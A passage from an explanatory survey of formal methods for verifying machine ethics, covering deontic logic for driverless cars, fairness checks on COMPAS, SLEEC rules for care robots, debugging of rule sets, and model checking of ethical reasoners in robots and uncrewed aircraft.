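3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.
6. You need not wait forever for a perfect gap before changing lanes.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas left out rules 4 and 5 as too vague to formalise. They expressed rule 6 as a permission, so a car may drive assertively but does not have to.

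In one version of Rule 3, each car ought to see to it that it never proceeds unless all the other cars have given way. If a car is sliding on a wet road and can't help proceeding, it can satisfy that duty only by getting the others to give way, so it becomes obliged to do so. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas changed the rule so that a car without right of way ought not to proceed. They also gave the cars as a group a duty to give right of way to some car, since otherwise traffic could come to a standstill.

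Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most striking result concerns RSS's principle that a driverless car is responsible only for potential accidents between itself and other cars. For example, a car might brake repeatedly, so that the car behind it brakes too and is hit by a third car. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret RSS as allowing the first car not to refrain from facilitating such an accident. In Horty's logic, deliberately not refraining from something is equivalent to doing it, so RSS allows the car to facilitate the accident. The derivation is valid, but it depends heavily on the interpretation, because having no responsibility for an accident is not obviously the same as having permission to help cause it. The result is good evidence that Mobileye should state which of the two it means.

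Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also built a model checker for the logic and applied it to a published highway controller. The checker determines whether the controller has an obligation, given the values in the model, not whether it meets that obligation. The controller had an obligation to ensure that there was never a collision only in the state where it had safely given up entering the highway. In every other state another car could hit it, so none of its actions could guarantee safety.

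In a modified model, a second car usually avoided collisions and yielding had a high value. When the first car had to choose whether to yield, it now had an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. Changing the values to favour not yielding removed that obligation and gave the car permission to drive aggressively. A designer who sets such values by trial and error could use the checker to see what duties they imply. A separate check must still show that the real controller chooses optimal actions.

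Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, combine duties with model checking in a simpler way. They build a model from obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions, then check it with temporal-logic queries. Someone still has to decide which actions belong in each class, but the verifier can use ordinary tools.

### Obligations for classifiers

A classifier sorts people into categories, so its main ethical problems concern fairness. Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, combine the standard deontic operators with temporal ones. They apply the resulting logic to a loan-approval system and to COMPAS, which estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. They report that both systems fail some fairness properties, and that COMPAS fails three of its five, including the prohibition on labelling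 people as recidivists because of sensitive attributes such as race.

The paper's theorems follow from axioms about what an ethical system is, so they show nothing about COMPAS in particular. One axiom implies that any system with an external explanation tool is ethical, and another implies that any ethical system is always fair. Together they imply that every classifier with such a tool is fair, which is plainly false.

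For the two real systems, Priya and Rao used Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. They make clear that Z3 reasons over a dataset of recorded decisions, not the classifier's inner workings. This limits what the results can show. In the COMPAS data, the predicate "the system considers sensitive attributes" is true of any person who is African-American. It therefore records the person's race and can't distinguish a system that uses race from one that doesn't.

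The formulas are a bigger problem. Let η mean that the system considers a person's sensitive attributes and σ that it labels the person a recidivist. Priya and Rao write the prohibition as ¬P(η ⇒ σ). By the standard definitions, this is equivalent to O(η ∧ ¬σ), which obliges the system to consider the person's sensitive attributes and not to label them a recidivist. The first obligation is the opposite of what was intended. Their rule against labelling people without prior offences has the same form, so it requires that each person have no prior offences. For loans, they express the duty to give every applicant a decision as O(approve ∨ ¬approve), which a system satisfies even if it never replies.

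The reported failures also don't follow from the procedure as printed. It declares the permission and obligation operators without axioms, so Z3 can interpret them in any way that makes a formula true, and each of the five COMPAS properties would pass when checked on its own. The checks therefore don't establish that COMPAS is unfair, though it may well be.

The quality of such a check also depends on where the requirements come from. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) applies deontic temporal logic to research that uses financial data to study mental health. The researchers identified the ethical issues through their institution's ethics review, a data protection impact assessment, the research literature and the EU AI Act. People can therefore compare each formula with its source.

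### Rules with exceptions

A SLEEC rule covers one situation and lists its exceptions. Townsend and colleagues introduced these rules in 2022, with a method that lets philosophers, lawyers and specialists write them in ordinary language. The writers identify broad principles and the robot's capabilities, draft a rule, look for conflicts, and revise the rule until they have resolved them. In one example, a nursing-home robot should open the curtains when a user asks. If the user is undressed, it should refuse and explain why, but if the user is also highly distressed, it should open them.

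Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate such rules into ordinary propositional logic. Let *a* mean that the user asks, *d* that the user is dressed and *h* that the user is highly distressed. Let *o* be an obligation to open the curtains, *n* an obligation not to, and *s* an obligation to explain. The curtain rule becomes

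(a ∧ d ⇒ o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h ⇒ n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h ⇒ o).

The robot's sensors supply *a*, *d* and *h*, and a standard solver works out which obligations follow. Deciding whether an obligation follows from the rules is hard in the worst case (coNP-complete), but no harder than for propositional formulas in general. Because the obligations are only variables, if one rule produced *o* and another produced *n*, the solver would find no contradiction until someone added that the robot can't do both.

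Troquard and colleagues take particular care over "unless", using the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". People tend to infer that she won't attend if she is in Rome, but the speaker could add, without contradiction, that she may still join remotely. "Unless" therefore specifies only what happens when the exception is false. Likewise, "call for help unless the person refuses" allows the robot to call even if the person refuses, as the temporal formula did. To forbid that, the writer has to add "in which case do not call".

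This translation has no deadlines. Yaman and colleagues' SLEECVAL tool translates rules into tock-CSP, a notation for processes that includes the passage of time, and rules for such tools can set time limits. A simple meal reminder for a care robot might be:

*when* MealTime *and* userAtHome *then* RemindUser *within* 10 minutes *unless* userAsleep

MealTime is the trigger, the event that activates the rule. The condition userAtHome is a guard, which must also be true, and RemindUser is the response, with a deadline of ten minutes. The final clause is a defeater, which here cancels the response. A defeater can also replace the response with another one, as in a fuller version of the duty to a fallen person:

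*when* PersonFallen *then* CallNurse *within* 1 minute
*unless* personRefuses *then* AskAgain *within* 5 minutes
*unless* heavyBleeding *then* CallAmbulance *within* 1 minute

A nurse could read this rule and object to the five minutes. But the rule is ambiguous when a person is bleeding heavily and has *not* refused help. Troquard and colleagues treat each defeater as an exception to the one before it, so the bleeding matters only if the person has refused. Of two people bleeding heavily, the robot would call an ambulance for the one who refuses help and only the nurse for the one who accepts it. They also mention a grouping in which the last true defeater decides the response, so both people get an ambulance. The curtain rule has the same outcome under both groupings, since the robot opens the curtains for a dressed and distressed user either way. Anyone who moves rules between tools should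 find out how each tool groups defeaters, and test a case where a later defeater is true and an earlier one false.

### Which form to use

Ranked principles suit a machine that must pick from a short list of options in circumstances nobody described in advance, such as an aircraft in an emergency. For any combination of violations, the ranking gives either an answer or a tie. It works best when people broadly agree on which violations are worst and don't expect small harms to add up to outweigh a worse one.

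Deontic logic suits settings where permissions matter or where one agent's duties depend on what others do, as in traffic. Writing it requires specialists, and the COMPAS formulas show how easily a plausible formula can mean something other than what its writer intended. A verifier should expand each formula into its basic operators and ask someone else to translate the result back into ordinary language.

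For a care robot, SLEEC rules are usually the best place to start, because the people who know the work can read them and set the deadlines. But the rules cover only the situations someone thought of, and two reasonable rules can conflict. Designers could add a short ranking to decide which rule takes priority, and use it in situations that no rule covers.

Many fairness requirements are easiest to state as a comparison between two cases, like the property about age for Germany's driverless cars, so specifications for classifiers often don't need any of the forms above.

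## Checking the rules before checking the machine

People can agree with every rule in a set and still miss a fault in the set as a whole. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, looked for such faults in 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots, a driverless car and a drone that treats diseased trees. The people who wrote the rules included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist and several engineers. Each team had already met to review its rules by hand and agree on them, but a checking tool then found at least one genuine fault in every set.

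Verifying the machine afterwards can't make up for this. If two rules conflict, no machine can always obey both, and if a rule is missing, a machine can obey the whole set and still cause harm. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, therefore place rule checking in the middle of a five-stage process:

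1. Engineers list what the machine can perceive and do.
2. Stakeholders choose principles such as autonomy, find something observable to stand for each one, and write rules about it.
3. Tools check the rules for faults, and stakeholders repair them.
4. Engineers build the rules into the machine.
5. Verifiers check that the machine complies.

If a stage fails, the team can return to an earlier one. If that doesn't help, the project stops. Calinescu and colleagues consider this a good outcome because it keeps a machine that would violate people's norms out of use. Their running example is ALMI, a prototype robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Its tasks include calling for help after a fall. ALMI's stakeholders used the person's assent to the call to represent autonomy.

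### Four faults in a rule set

The definitions below follow *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a description of the tool that Feng and colleagues used. The examples come from their study.

| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, the machine can't avoid breaking a rule. | One rule tells a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. Another tells it not to open them for 40 minutes. |
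| Redundancy | Removing the rule would not allow any new behaviour. | A robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. Other rules already make it give a signal at once and open them within 20 minutes of the signal. |
| Insufficiency | The machine can obey every rule and still do something people want to prevent. | The rules let patients disconnect the sensors that monitor their health. |
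| Over-restrictiveness | The machine can't do something it is meant to do without breaking a rule. | A robot should stay with a fallen person for 30 minutes. The rules make it call support within 10 minutes and leave within 15 minutes of the call. |

The curtain conflict is *vacuous*, meaning it arises every time the rule applies, whereas a *situational* conflict arises only in particular circumstances. Careful readers seem good at spotting vacuous conflicts. Feng and colleagues found no vacuous conflicts, which they attribute to the manual review, but they found 20 situational ones.

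Redundancy is the least serious of these faults, but it can cause trouble later, when someone relaxes a deadline in one rule without noticing that other rules still impose the old one.

A tool can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. To find insufficiency and over-restrictiveness, it also needs somebody to list the behaviours the machine should never show and the ones it must be able to show. The tool won't check for a danger that nobody thought to list.

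### Checking rules in pairs

Calinescu and colleagues recommend two complementary methods. The older one compares two rules at a time. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) translate each rule into a process in tock-CSP, where an event called *tock* marks the passing of one unit of time. The tool runs the two processes in parallel, and an event they share can happen only if both rules allow it. The rules conflict if a model checker finds a state from which nothing more can happen, except perhaps further tocks.

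One example is a firefighting drone with two rules. The first tells it to go home within a minute if its battery is critical and the air is cooler than 25 °C. The second forbids it to go home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm, for instance because people may be standing at its base. Each rule is sensible, but they can conflict. If the battery becomes critical in cool air and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, a drone that hasn't yet left has 47 seconds to go home under the first rule, while the second forbids it to leave for five minutes. It could have obeyed both rules by going home during the first 13 seconds.

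To find redundancy, the tool checks whether one rule in a pair excludes everything the other does. Rules that share no event can't interfere with each other, so the tool can skip those pairs. In one case study with 21 rules, only 49 of the 210 pairs needed checking.

Getir Yaman and colleagues tried the method on two sets of rules. The drone's 17 rules contained eight conflicts and 22 redundancies, and the experts reduced them to nine rules. A robot that helps people dress had 21 rules with three conflicts and six redundancies, and ended up with 16. The experts confirmed that every reported fault was real. But the experts had written their rules separately, so several wrote much the same rule, sometimes with different names for the same event. The researchers also added four sample rules of their own to the drone's set and seven artificial ones to the robot's. The counts are therefore a poor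 guide to how many faults a team would leave in rules it wrote together.

*Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) describes SLEEC-TK, a toolkit for this method. Its counterexamples are strings of events and tocks, which lawyers and nurses can't easily read. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) presents an add-on in which a language model explains them. The model's explanation could be wrong, so someone who can read the original counterexample should compare the two.

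### Checking the whole set at once

Some faults involve three or more rules. In the redundancy example, the 30-minute rule follows from the other two curtain rules together but from neither alone, so checking the rules in pairs would miss the redundancy.

LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool built by Feng and colleagues, translates the whole set of rules into first-order logic, which can express statements about every event of some kind or about at least one. It then uses a solver to check whether certain runs of the system are possible. A rule is redundant if no run breaks it while obeying all the others. The set is insufficient if some run obeys every rule but still contains an unwanted behaviour, and over-restrictive if no run obeys every rule and contains the desired behaviour. A rule has a vacuous conflict if no run can trigger it while obeying the whole set.

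Situational conflicts are harder to find because the solver has to identify a situation from which *every* continuation breaks a rule. LEGOS-SLEEC instead looks for cases where a rule is triggered while other rules block its response for the whole time allowed. Every conflict it finds this way is real, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some conflicts don't take this form, so finding none doesn't prove there are none.

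They report the following genuine faults in the 233 rules:

| Fault | Number found |
|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 |
| Redundancy | 8 |
| Over-restrictiveness | 2 |
| Insufficiency | 38 |

These add up to 68, although the abstract gives 62. The teams dismissed six more reports of insufficiency as spurious. The tool took less than a minute per set on a laptop.

The manual review missed the conflicts, which were hard to spot because each depended on the values of two or three measures out of 20 or more. To find one, a reader would have had to imagine an unusual combination of circumstances and apply the right rules to it. Insufficiency was the most common fault and the hardest to judge. For instance, the stakeholders had to discuss whether letting patients disconnect their sensors was bad at all. Of their changes to the rules, 60% added a new rule and 10% deleted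 one.

The study had no control group, and the stakeholders were co-authors of the paper, although Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who built the tool. The number of insufficiencies also depends on how many unwanted behaviours people listed. Still, the conflicts don't depend on anyone's opinion of the tool, and 20 is a lot for rules that people had already agreed on.

### A fall followed by a fire

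Two of ALMI's rules show how a situational conflict works. After a smoke alarm, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. After it detects a person on the floor, it must call within four minutes if the person assents. Otherwise, it must not call for four minutes.

Suppose a person falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute *s*. The robot must then call by minute *s* + 2. If the refusal bars calls until minute *b*, the rules conflict when the deadline arrives before the bar has ended:

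*s* + 2 ≤ *b*, or equivalently *s* ≤ *b* − 2.

(This counts the last instant of the bar as part of it, as Feng and colleagues' definitions do.)

Calinescu and colleagues are inconsistent about *b*. Their printed rule has four minutes, but in the discussion they propose to shorten the bar "from 3 minutes to 1 minute". The result differs in each case:

| Bar on calls | Alarm times that cause a conflict | Example |
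|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | From minute 0 to minute 2 | Alarm at 1:30, call due by 3:30, bar lasts until 4:00 |
| 3 minutes | From minute 0 to minute 1 | Alarm at 0:30, call due by 2:30, bar lasts until 3:00 |
| 1 minute | None | Alarm at 0:00, bar ends at 1:00, call due by 2:00 |

They also write that the conflict arises if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall, which fits neither version. With a four-minute bar and an alarm at 2:30, the robot can satisfy both rules by calling after 4:00 and before its 4:30 deadline. But it would then wait 90 seconds to report a fire because someone didn't want help getting up, which is hard to defend.

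A one-minute bar removes the conflict if the fall comes first, since at least a minute always remains for the call, but not if the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds at 0:00 and the robot, which has until 2:00, hasn't called yet. At 1:30 the person falls and refuses help, so the robot is barred from calling until 2:30. The drone's rules conflict in the same way, because a ban starts while a duty is already running and ends after the duty's deadline. A fall detector that reports the same person again every minute would cause a similar problem, because each report would renew the bar.

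The underlying mistake is that one event, CallEmergencySupport, covers both calls. Someone who refuses help after a fall hasn't refused the fire brigade. If the robot had a separate event for each call, the rules would share no event and could not conflict, whatever the timing. Calinescu and colleagues instead give the smoke alarm priority in the robot's runtime checks. That could also work, but the priority isn't in their revised rules, so anyone who checks those rules alone will still find the conflict.

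Shortening the bar also has an ethical drawback, because the person's refusal now protects them from an unwanted call for one minute instead of four. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar conflict in a system of body sensors, where one rule requires notifying a caregiver and another blocks the notification. It treats the conflict as a trade-off between preventing harm and respecting the user's autonomy and privacy. A tool can detect such a trade-off, but the people affected should decide how to resolve it, even when an engineer has a quick fix for the timing.

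ALMI's rule about falls is also over-restrictive. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule treats them like someone who refuses, and the robot can't call emergency services until four minutes have passed. This delay defeats the rule's purpose, which is surely to get a prompt call. After four minutes the robot may call, but no rule about falls requires it to. Calinescu and colleagues therefore overstate the problem slightly when they write that the robot can never call for an unresponsive person on the floor.

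The revised rule bars the call only if the person is responsive and doesn't assent. The robot now has to tell whether someone is responsive, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply, so the team must go back to the first stage and add that capability. Even then, a person who refuses help could lie on the floor for hours without any rule requiring the robot to ask again. LEGOS-SLEEC would report this as an insufficiency only if someone had listed it as an unwanted behaviour.

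### The smart home that would not evacuate

Rules can also be wrong without conflicting. The smart home that refused to evacuate people from a fire in the dark is a good example, and Dennis and Fisher print a simplified model of it that is small enough to check by hand. The house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Four mechanisms determine what follows:

- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
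- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house.

As before, the utilities are −1 for the lights being on and +10 for people being safe. The model includes no others, so the rest count as 0 here. In the model, the intended consequence of an evacuation attempt is that people leave, and the intended consequence of turning on the lights is that the lights are on.

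The principle of double effect has five conditions in this system. One of them depends on causation, which the reasoner decides with a "but for" test: *x* caused *y* if both happened and *y* would not have happened without *x*. If there is a fire at night and the house turns on the lights and attempts an evacuation, the conditions give these results:

| Condition | Values in the printed model | Result |
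|---|---|---|
| 1. The action's own utility is not negative. | 0 for both actions | holds |
| 2. No intended consequence has negative utility. | lights on: −1 | fails |
| 3. Some intended consequence has positive utility. | people leave: 0; lights on: −1 | fails |
| 4. No negative consequence is a means to a positive one. | lights on (−1) causes people to be safe (+10) | fails |
| 5. The total utility is positive. | −1 + 10 = 9 | holds |

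Dennis and Fisher blame condition 4: without the lights, people can't see, so they don't leave and aren't safe.

Conditions 2 and 3 also fail in the printed model. The failure of condition 3 is unrelated to the lights and would prevent an evacuation even in daylight, because the model gives people leaving a value of 0 and doesn't mark their safety as intended. These extra failures may come from simplifying the model for publication, since Dennis and Fisher don't mention them. Whatever their cause, they are easy to overlook, even in a model of about ten lines.

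The other three options fail condition 5. Turning on the lights alone has a total of −1. Attempting an evacuation in the dark has a total of 0, because nobody can leave, and doing nothing also has a total of 0. During a fire at night, the reasoner therefore classifies every option as impermissible, including doing nothing.

Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The −1 then belongs to "electricity used", which causes nothing else, so condition 4 holds. Condition 2 holds as they word it but not as they formalise it, because their formula requires every intended consequence to be strictly positive and the lights now count as 0. Condition 3 still fails. For the house to evacuate, someone must also list people's safety as an intended consequence of the evacuation attempt, and the reasoner must use the wording of condition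 2 instead of the formula.

A bigger worry about this repair is that it changes the verdict by moving a negative value within the model, although nothing in the house has changed. In the trolley problem, the same change can permit pushing a person into the trolley's path to save five others, which people often use double effect to condemn. If the harm belongs to "person on the track", it is the means of stopping the trolley, and condition 4 forbids the push. If the death is modelled as a *further* consequence of being on the track, it causes nothing else, so it is not a means. With −1 for a death and +1 for each life saved, the total is +4, and the push passes all five conditions if saving the five is the intended consequence. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Anyone who adopts the repair should therefore check that the reasoner still forbids what it ought to forbid.

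### Sign-off and scenario properties

The smart home shows that stakeholders' sign-off doesn't make a system correct by construction. Sign-off is still good evidence that people accept the principles, and that evidence isn't available for a machine with no readable rules. But sign-off is much weaker evidence that people accept everything the rules imply. The teams in Feng and colleagues' study, for example, had approved rules that no machine could always obey.

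A rule can also get past both people and consistency checks. One of the rules for the dressing robot is:

*when* UserFallen *then* SupportCalled *within* 1 minute
*unless not* assentToSupportCalls
*unless* emergency

Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot needs the user's assent except in an emergency. But in their version of the language, the last true defeater determines the response, and a defeater without a response cancels the duty. So in an emergency, this rule doesn't require the robot to call anyone, even if the user wants it to. The rule passed the checks for conflict and redundancy, and the robot's design then passed verification against it. The consistency checks didn't flag the rule because a rule can require too little without contradicting anything.

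A *scenario property*, used in what Dennis calls scenario probing, could catch this error. It leaves open everything the scenario doesn't mention. For the dressing robot, a suitable property is that the robot calls support within a minute if the user has fallen and it is an emergency. For the smart home, Dennis and Fisher tried to prove that the house always chooses to evacuate in a fire, day or night, whatever else is true.

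An ordinary test, by contrast, fixes every detail. If the developers had tested a corrected version of condition 3 with a fire at noon, the house would have evacuated and they might have been satisfied. The scenario property also covers the night, so trying to prove it reveals the case where the lights matter.

Dennis and Fisher regard such properties as closer to validation than verification, even though a model checker checks them. Suppose a verifier has already proved that the reasoner follows its rules correctly. If a scenario property then fails, either the rules or people's expectations are wrong, and the stakeholders have a specific case to discuss. They can more easily decide whether a house should evacuate at night than whether they accept condition 4.

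Checking scenario properties can also reveal a missing principle. In Dennis and Fisher's emergency-landing example, an uncrewed aircraft may have to choose between an empty road and a field with overhead power lines. Both options violate only the principle against damaging property, so they tie. People who want the aircraft to prefer the road can't prove that it will until they add a principle or a tie-break.

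This method's weakness is that people choose the scenarios. If the people who wrote the rules also write the properties, they may overlook the same cases twice, so it is better to ask for scenarios from people who haven't seen the formal rules, such as night staff in a care home. Nobody can list every situation, and Calinescu and colleagues say that the field still needs criteria for deciding when a rule set is sufficient. In the meantime, a team can keep every scenario that has exposed a fault and check it again whenever the rules change. Even a change to one deadline, like the one in ALMI's rule about falls, justifies rechecking them all.

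## Model checking the ethical reasoner

Even with good rules, a verifier must show that the reasoner follows them. The usual method is to separate the reasoner from the rest of the machine, give it every combination of inputs it could receive, and use a model checker to test each choice the reasoner makes. The verifier doesn't need a detailed model of the world, because the inputs cover anything the world could do. But the number of combinations grows very quickly, and the check covers only the properties the verifier thought to specify.

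### The consequence engine

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, verified a consequence engine, which predicts the outcome of each action open to a robot and keeps only the most ethical actions. Winfield's group had designed it for a scenario in which a person walks towards a hole. The robot normally avoids bumping into people, but here it should step into the person's path, because bumping into them is better than letting them fall.

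The original engine was a Python program that gave each action a single score, mixing people's safety with the distance to the robot's goal. Dennis and colleagues rewrote it as a separate declarative program with four inputs:

- the actions open to the robot
- a simulator's prediction of what each action does to each kind of actor, such as "human falls in hole"
- a severity for each outcome (Winfield's group suggested 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling in the hole)
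- an order of precedence among the actors, with humans before robots.

The engine starts with the most protected kind of actor, *h*. For each action *a*, it adds up the severity of everything that happens to *h*, which gives a total S_h(*a*). It then keeps only the actions with the lowest total:

keep(*h*, A) = {*a* ∈ A : S_h(*a*) ≤ S_h(*b*) for every *b* ∈ A}.

It repeats this for the next kind of actor, using only the actions that are left. An invented example with four actions shows the effect:

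| Action | Human total | Robot total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on to the goal | 10 (hole) | 0 | out at the human stage |
| Stand still | 10 (hole) | 0 | out at the human stage |
| Block the path at the edge of the hole | 4 (collision) | 14 (collision, hole) | out at the robot stage |
| Block the path further back | 4 (collision) | 4 (collision) | selected |

If several actions remain, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

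This order requires the robot to accept its own destruction to spare someone a slight harm. Dennis and colleagues give this as a limitation and suggest that a robot might reasonably move "too close" to a person to avoid destruction.

Adding up the harm to all humans has a different drawback. With the suggested severities, three collisions total 12 and one fall totals 10, so the engine would let one person fall into the hole to save three others from collisions.

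### The proof in isolation

To verify the engine, Dennis and colleagues connected it to a test environment that offers four abstract actions, a₁ to a₄. For each action, the environment can predict any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision and the robot in a collision. Each action therefore has 2⁴ = 16 possible predictions, and the model checker AJPF explored all 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations across the four actions.

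The main property is that the engine selects an action that drops the human in the hole only if every other action does so too. For a₁, this is

G((selected(a₁) ∧ hole(a₁)) ⇒ (hole(a₂) ∧ hole(a₃) ∧ hole(a₄))),

where hole(a) means that the simulator predicts a human in the hole after action a. All four actions have this outcome in 2¹² = 4,096 of the cases. In the other 61,440, the engine never selects an action that drops the human in the hole.

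The formula covers only falls, but the same is true of harm to humans in general. The engine selects an action with the lowest human total, so it selects one with a total above zero only if every action has a total above zero.

Dennis and colleagues proved similar theorems for the other outcomes. For example, if the selected action puts the robot in the hole, every alternative also does so, puts the human in the hole or leads to a collision involving the human. They conclude that the engine captures the priorities they intended.

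The theorems they describe are weaker than that. Suppose every action drops the human in the hole, and a₁ drops the robot in as well. The engine ought to reject a₁, but a faulty engine that selected it would satisfy both theorems, because every alternative has the human in the hole. To rule this out, the verifier should state the whole comparison. Writing H and R for the human and robot totals, the property is that if the engine selects *a*, then for every alternative *b*

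H(*a*) < H(*b*), or H(*a*) = H(*b*) and R(*a*) ≤ R(*b*).

The engine as described satisfies this property, since it follows from the two filtering steps. But a model checker would need the stronger formula to detect a version of the program that violates it.

The test environment predicts at most one fall and one collision for humans, so the proof never tests the rule for adding up harm to several people. The proof also covers only a single choice. The engine looks one action ahead, and Dennis and colleagues point out that an action could look harmless but lead to a position where every further action is unethical.

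### An aircraft with no ordinary plan left

The same researchers had already verified ethical choices by an uncrewed aircraft. The 2013 version of that work, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an agent that normally flies by plans that follow the rules of the air, which it treats as ethical by default. If no such plan applies, or all have failed, the agent requests new ones from a planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it could violate, and the agent chooses by rank.

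The researchers developed three scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, an aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe landing site. Violations are ranked, with worse violations ranked higher.

| Emergency plan | Concerns it could violate, with rank |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
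| Field with people in it | people (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The aircraft lands on the road. In Dennis and Fisher's later version of this example, which has only four broad principles, the road and the power lines tie. The more detailed list breaks the tie because landing near the power lines also endangers objects on the ground.

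Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, lists three ways in which the verifiers searched the aircraft's possible situations:

- They gave the agent anonymous plans with every combination of violated concerns, and checked that it always chose the least unethical one.
- They fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available, as in the earlier check on road landings.
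- They fixed the plans and consequences but varied whether each plan worked.

The 2013 paper reports a search of the last kind. The agent turns right to avoid an aircraft approaching head-on, as the rules of the air require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The agent can then turn left, which breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2); return to base, which risks a collision with an aircraft (rank 4); or make an emergency landing, which risks the same collision, endangers objects on the ground and may breach the low-flying rule. Dennis and colleagues proved four properties, one for each concern. Roughly, if the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates that concern or one at least as serious.

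Each proof took between 21 and 25 seconds and covered 54 states. Nallur reports, second-hand, that checking four properties took four days in the longer 2016 study. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because searching every combination of violated concerns is a far larger task than searching three fixed plans. But neither figure is a good guide to how long it would take to verify another reasoner.

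Like the consequence engine's properties, these four do not guarantee that the agent always makes the best choice. Suppose turning left has failed, and a faulty agent makes an emergency landing without first trying to return to base. The landing carries the same risk of collision as returning to base and adds two other violations, so it is the worse choice. But all four properties still hold, because returning to base also violates the most serious concern. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties could establish this guarantee.

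A wrong ranking can also pass unnoticed. In the scenario where the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, the text ranks damage to the aircraft as least serious (1) and a collision with a manned aircraft as most serious (4). The printed program reverses the numbers. If higher numbers are worse, as in the rest of the paper, the program would send the aircraft straight on towards the manned aircraft. This is probably a slip in the printed listing, since the paper reports that the agent turned left. But a proof that the agent makes the least bad choice *according to its ranking* would succeed with either set of numbers.

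In *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, Mermet derives a set of formal properties from an ethical rule that ranks conflicting moral rules. Deriving the properties systematically is a good way to avoid gaps between them, but it can't correct a mistake in the ranking.

### Asimov's laws on a humanoid robot

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues went further by verifying a reasoner that also controlled a real robot, a small humanoid called a NAO. A second NAO played the human. The researchers used Asimov's three laws as the ethical code for the tests because the laws are simple and well known, not because they thought them adequate.

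The reasoner compares the available tasks two at a time:

1. The better task keeps the human further from danger.
2. If the tasks tie, the better one brings the robot closer to the objective a human has ordered.
3. If they still tie, the better one keeps the robot further from danger.

Two tasks tie on a law if both pass a threshold the designers set. If the tasks tie on all three laws, the reasoner compares walking distance or waiting time. It chooses the task that beats every other task.

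Let *x* ≺₁ *y* mean that task *x* is better than task *y* under the first law, and similarly for ≺₂ and ≺₃. The three properties, as Bremner and colleagues describe them in words, are:

| Law | Property |
|---|---|
| Protect humans | G(chosen(*x*) ⇒ ¬(*y* ≺₁ *x*)) |
| Obey | G((chosen(*x*) ∧ *y* ≺₂ *x*) ⇒ *x* ≺₁ *y*) |
| Protect itself | G((chosen(*x*) ∧ *y* ≺₃ *x*) ⇒ (*x* ≺₁ *y* ∨ *x* ≺₂ *y*)) |

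For example, the robot may choose a task that is worse for obedience only if that task is better for the human. Together, the three properties capture the whole order of the laws, so they don't have the gap in the earlier studies.

The formulas printed in the paper don't all match the description. The one for the first law requires that the chosen task must *not* be better for the human, and the one for the third law has two of the comparisons swapped. All three refer to a belief called *current_plan*, but the program as printed stores its choice as *current_task*. If a verifier ran these formulas on that program, the checker would report success whatever the robot chose, because the condition "if the robot has chosen this plan" would never be true.

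These are probably errors in the write-up, since the descriptions in words are right. A verifier can guard against such errors by also checking a property that should fail, such as "the robot never chooses task 1". If that property passes too, there is an error in the formula or the model.

A strength of the study is its close link to the robot's own code. Bremner and colleagues wrote the reasoner with a Python library for BDI agents, and a translator automatically converted it into a form AJPF can check. They still ran the proof on a translation, so for full assurance they recommend a model checker that works on Python directly.

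### State explosion

When Bremner and colleagues ran the verification with two tasks, AJPF covered 1,192 states and took 43 to 52 seconds per property on a desktop computer. They stopped the three-task verification after a week.

Under each law, a pair of tasks has three possible rankings: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. With three laws, two tasks form one pair and give 3³ = 27 cases. Three tasks form three pairs and give 3⁹ = 19,683 cases, and four tasks form six pairs and give 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, cases.

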